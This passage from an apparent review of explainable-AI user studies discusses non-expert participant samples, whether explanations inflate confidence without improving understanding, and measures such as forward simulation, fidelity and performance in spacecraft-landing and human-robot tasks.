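Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning and that they tested only one game and one kind of explanation. A better test could use the trees they also fitted to agents that land a simulated spacecraft, where the features are physical quantities such as height and vertical speed. In one of these trees, the agent fires the main engine in some states where the craft is falling quickly. Participants could study that tree, put it away, and then use a picture of the craft in a new position to predict what the agent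 would do.

### Who counted as a non-expert

Anderson and colleagues had the clearest rule for choosing non-experts. They excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken a course in AI. Even so, 63 of their 124 participants were studying engineering and 25 were studying science. Love and colleagues collected no personal details, to keep the test short, but thought that most of their passers-by were science or engineering students. The Sudoku players and the people in the trajectory-matching pilot also had technical backgrounds.

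Wang and colleagues' sample was broader. The 202 people in their analysis lived in the United States and were 33 years old on average, and only five had ever worked with an automated teammate. However, all had completed at least 500 jobs on a website for paid online tasks, so they had a lot of practice following written instructions on a screen.

People with technical training are probably quicker to understand a bar chart or an "if" sentence, so these studies may overestimate how much explanations would help a cleaner or a hospital porter. People without AI training may also have relevant experience of other kinds, as when a nurse knows nothing about reinforcement learning but a great deal about her ward. Most of these studies gave everybody an unfamiliar game, so participants had little knowledge of their own with which to check an explanation.

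Knowledge of the task changes how people respond to AI. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, students were more willing than experienced controllers to use AI and expected it to affect their work more. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts most often asked an agent for an explanation when it disagreed with their first decision. A student playing a new game may have no firm opinion for the agent to disagree with.

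### Confidence without understanding

One objection to the whole field is that explanations make people feel they understand a robot without improving their understanding. That could be worse than giving no explanation, because people who know they don't understand a machine are likely to be careful around it.

Wang and colleagues' study provides some of the best evidence for this objection. Besides the result for confidence levels, their first analysis found that showing players two sensor readings raised their ratings of their own understanding but made no significant difference to trust, decisions or missions. However, when the researchers later compared all four conditions, players' ratings of their understanding were no longer significantly higher with two sensor readings than with the verdict alone.

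To test the objection directly, researchers would have to ask people how sure they are and then check whether they are right. Wang and colleagues asked people about their understanding but didn't test it. Anderson and colleagues tested predictions but left out confidence ratings for lack of time, and Love and colleagues used no questionnaires. Lee and colleagues used both kinds of measure and found the opposite mismatch, with people improving without feeling that they understood more. The evidence best supports a weaker claim, that people's ratings of their own understanding are unreliable and can be too high or too low.

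Many researchers still depend on such ratings. In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, for example, people who had worked with a rescue robot answered eight questions about how understandable and predictable it seemed. A reasonable reply to the objection is that this kind of measure is at fault and better tests would show which explanations work.

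The most common alternative is to have people predict what a system will do, which Doshi-Velez and Kim called forward simulation in 2017. Asking people to rate their confidence in each prediction would also reveal overconfidence, which critics worry about. If someone is 90% sure of each of 10 predictions and gets six right, she is overconfident by 30 percentage points. An explanation that raised her score to seven but made her completely certain would leave her just as overconfident.

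The questions also have to cover more than the explanation does. In Love and colleagues' test, people read that gaze mattered and then, in the question about Bob, had to predict the effect of gaze. Asking about distance as well would show whether they had learned anything more general about the robot. Anderson and colleagues used written descriptions as well as predictions, which follows Hoffman and colleagues' recommendation to measure mental models in more than one way. Without the predictions, their combined explanation would have looked like a clear success.

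When a study measures performance on a shared task, people can score well just by obeying. With Wang and colleagues' reliable robot, a player who followed every instruction without thinking would have made no mistakes. Difficult cases are more informative. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* tested people who diagnosed spacecraft faults with help from an AI system. They did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the more advanced explanations helped most in those cases, so a study that used only easy faults could have missed much of the benefit.

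Some measures need no participants, such as fidelity, which Qian and colleagues calculated as the percentage of states in which the readable copy chose the same action as the original agent. A decision tree matched one spacecraft-landing agent in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of its reward. A copy of the same agent based on logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, matched it in 73% of states and earned 198.4% of its reward. Qian and colleagues treat reward as the main measure of a copy's quality. Reward is a sensible measure if the copy will replace the agent, but a copy that lands the craft much better than the original is a misleading guide to what the original will do.

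In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task*, Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) compared types of explanation in a spaceflight simulator. They separately measured performance, workload, trust, preference and situation awareness (how well a person knows what is going on around them). Measuring these in the same task makes it possible to check whether people perform best with the type of explanation they prefer.

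Another reply to the objection is that people need to do something with an explanation before it improves their understanding. Lee and colleagues' lessons with tests and feedback support this, while the study of wrong examples was inconclusive. But activity isn't always enough. All of Anderson and colleagues' participants made 14 predictions and saw what the agent did after each one, yet those given both explanations still did worst in some situations.

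Active tasks also take time, so they suit training better than a working shift. The experts in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* found explanations useful but rarely asked for them while working, mainly because of time pressure. In one of the three ways of working with the agent, the agent made decisions so fast that all the experts felt overwhelmed, and they thought they had learned more from watching it than from reading its explanations.
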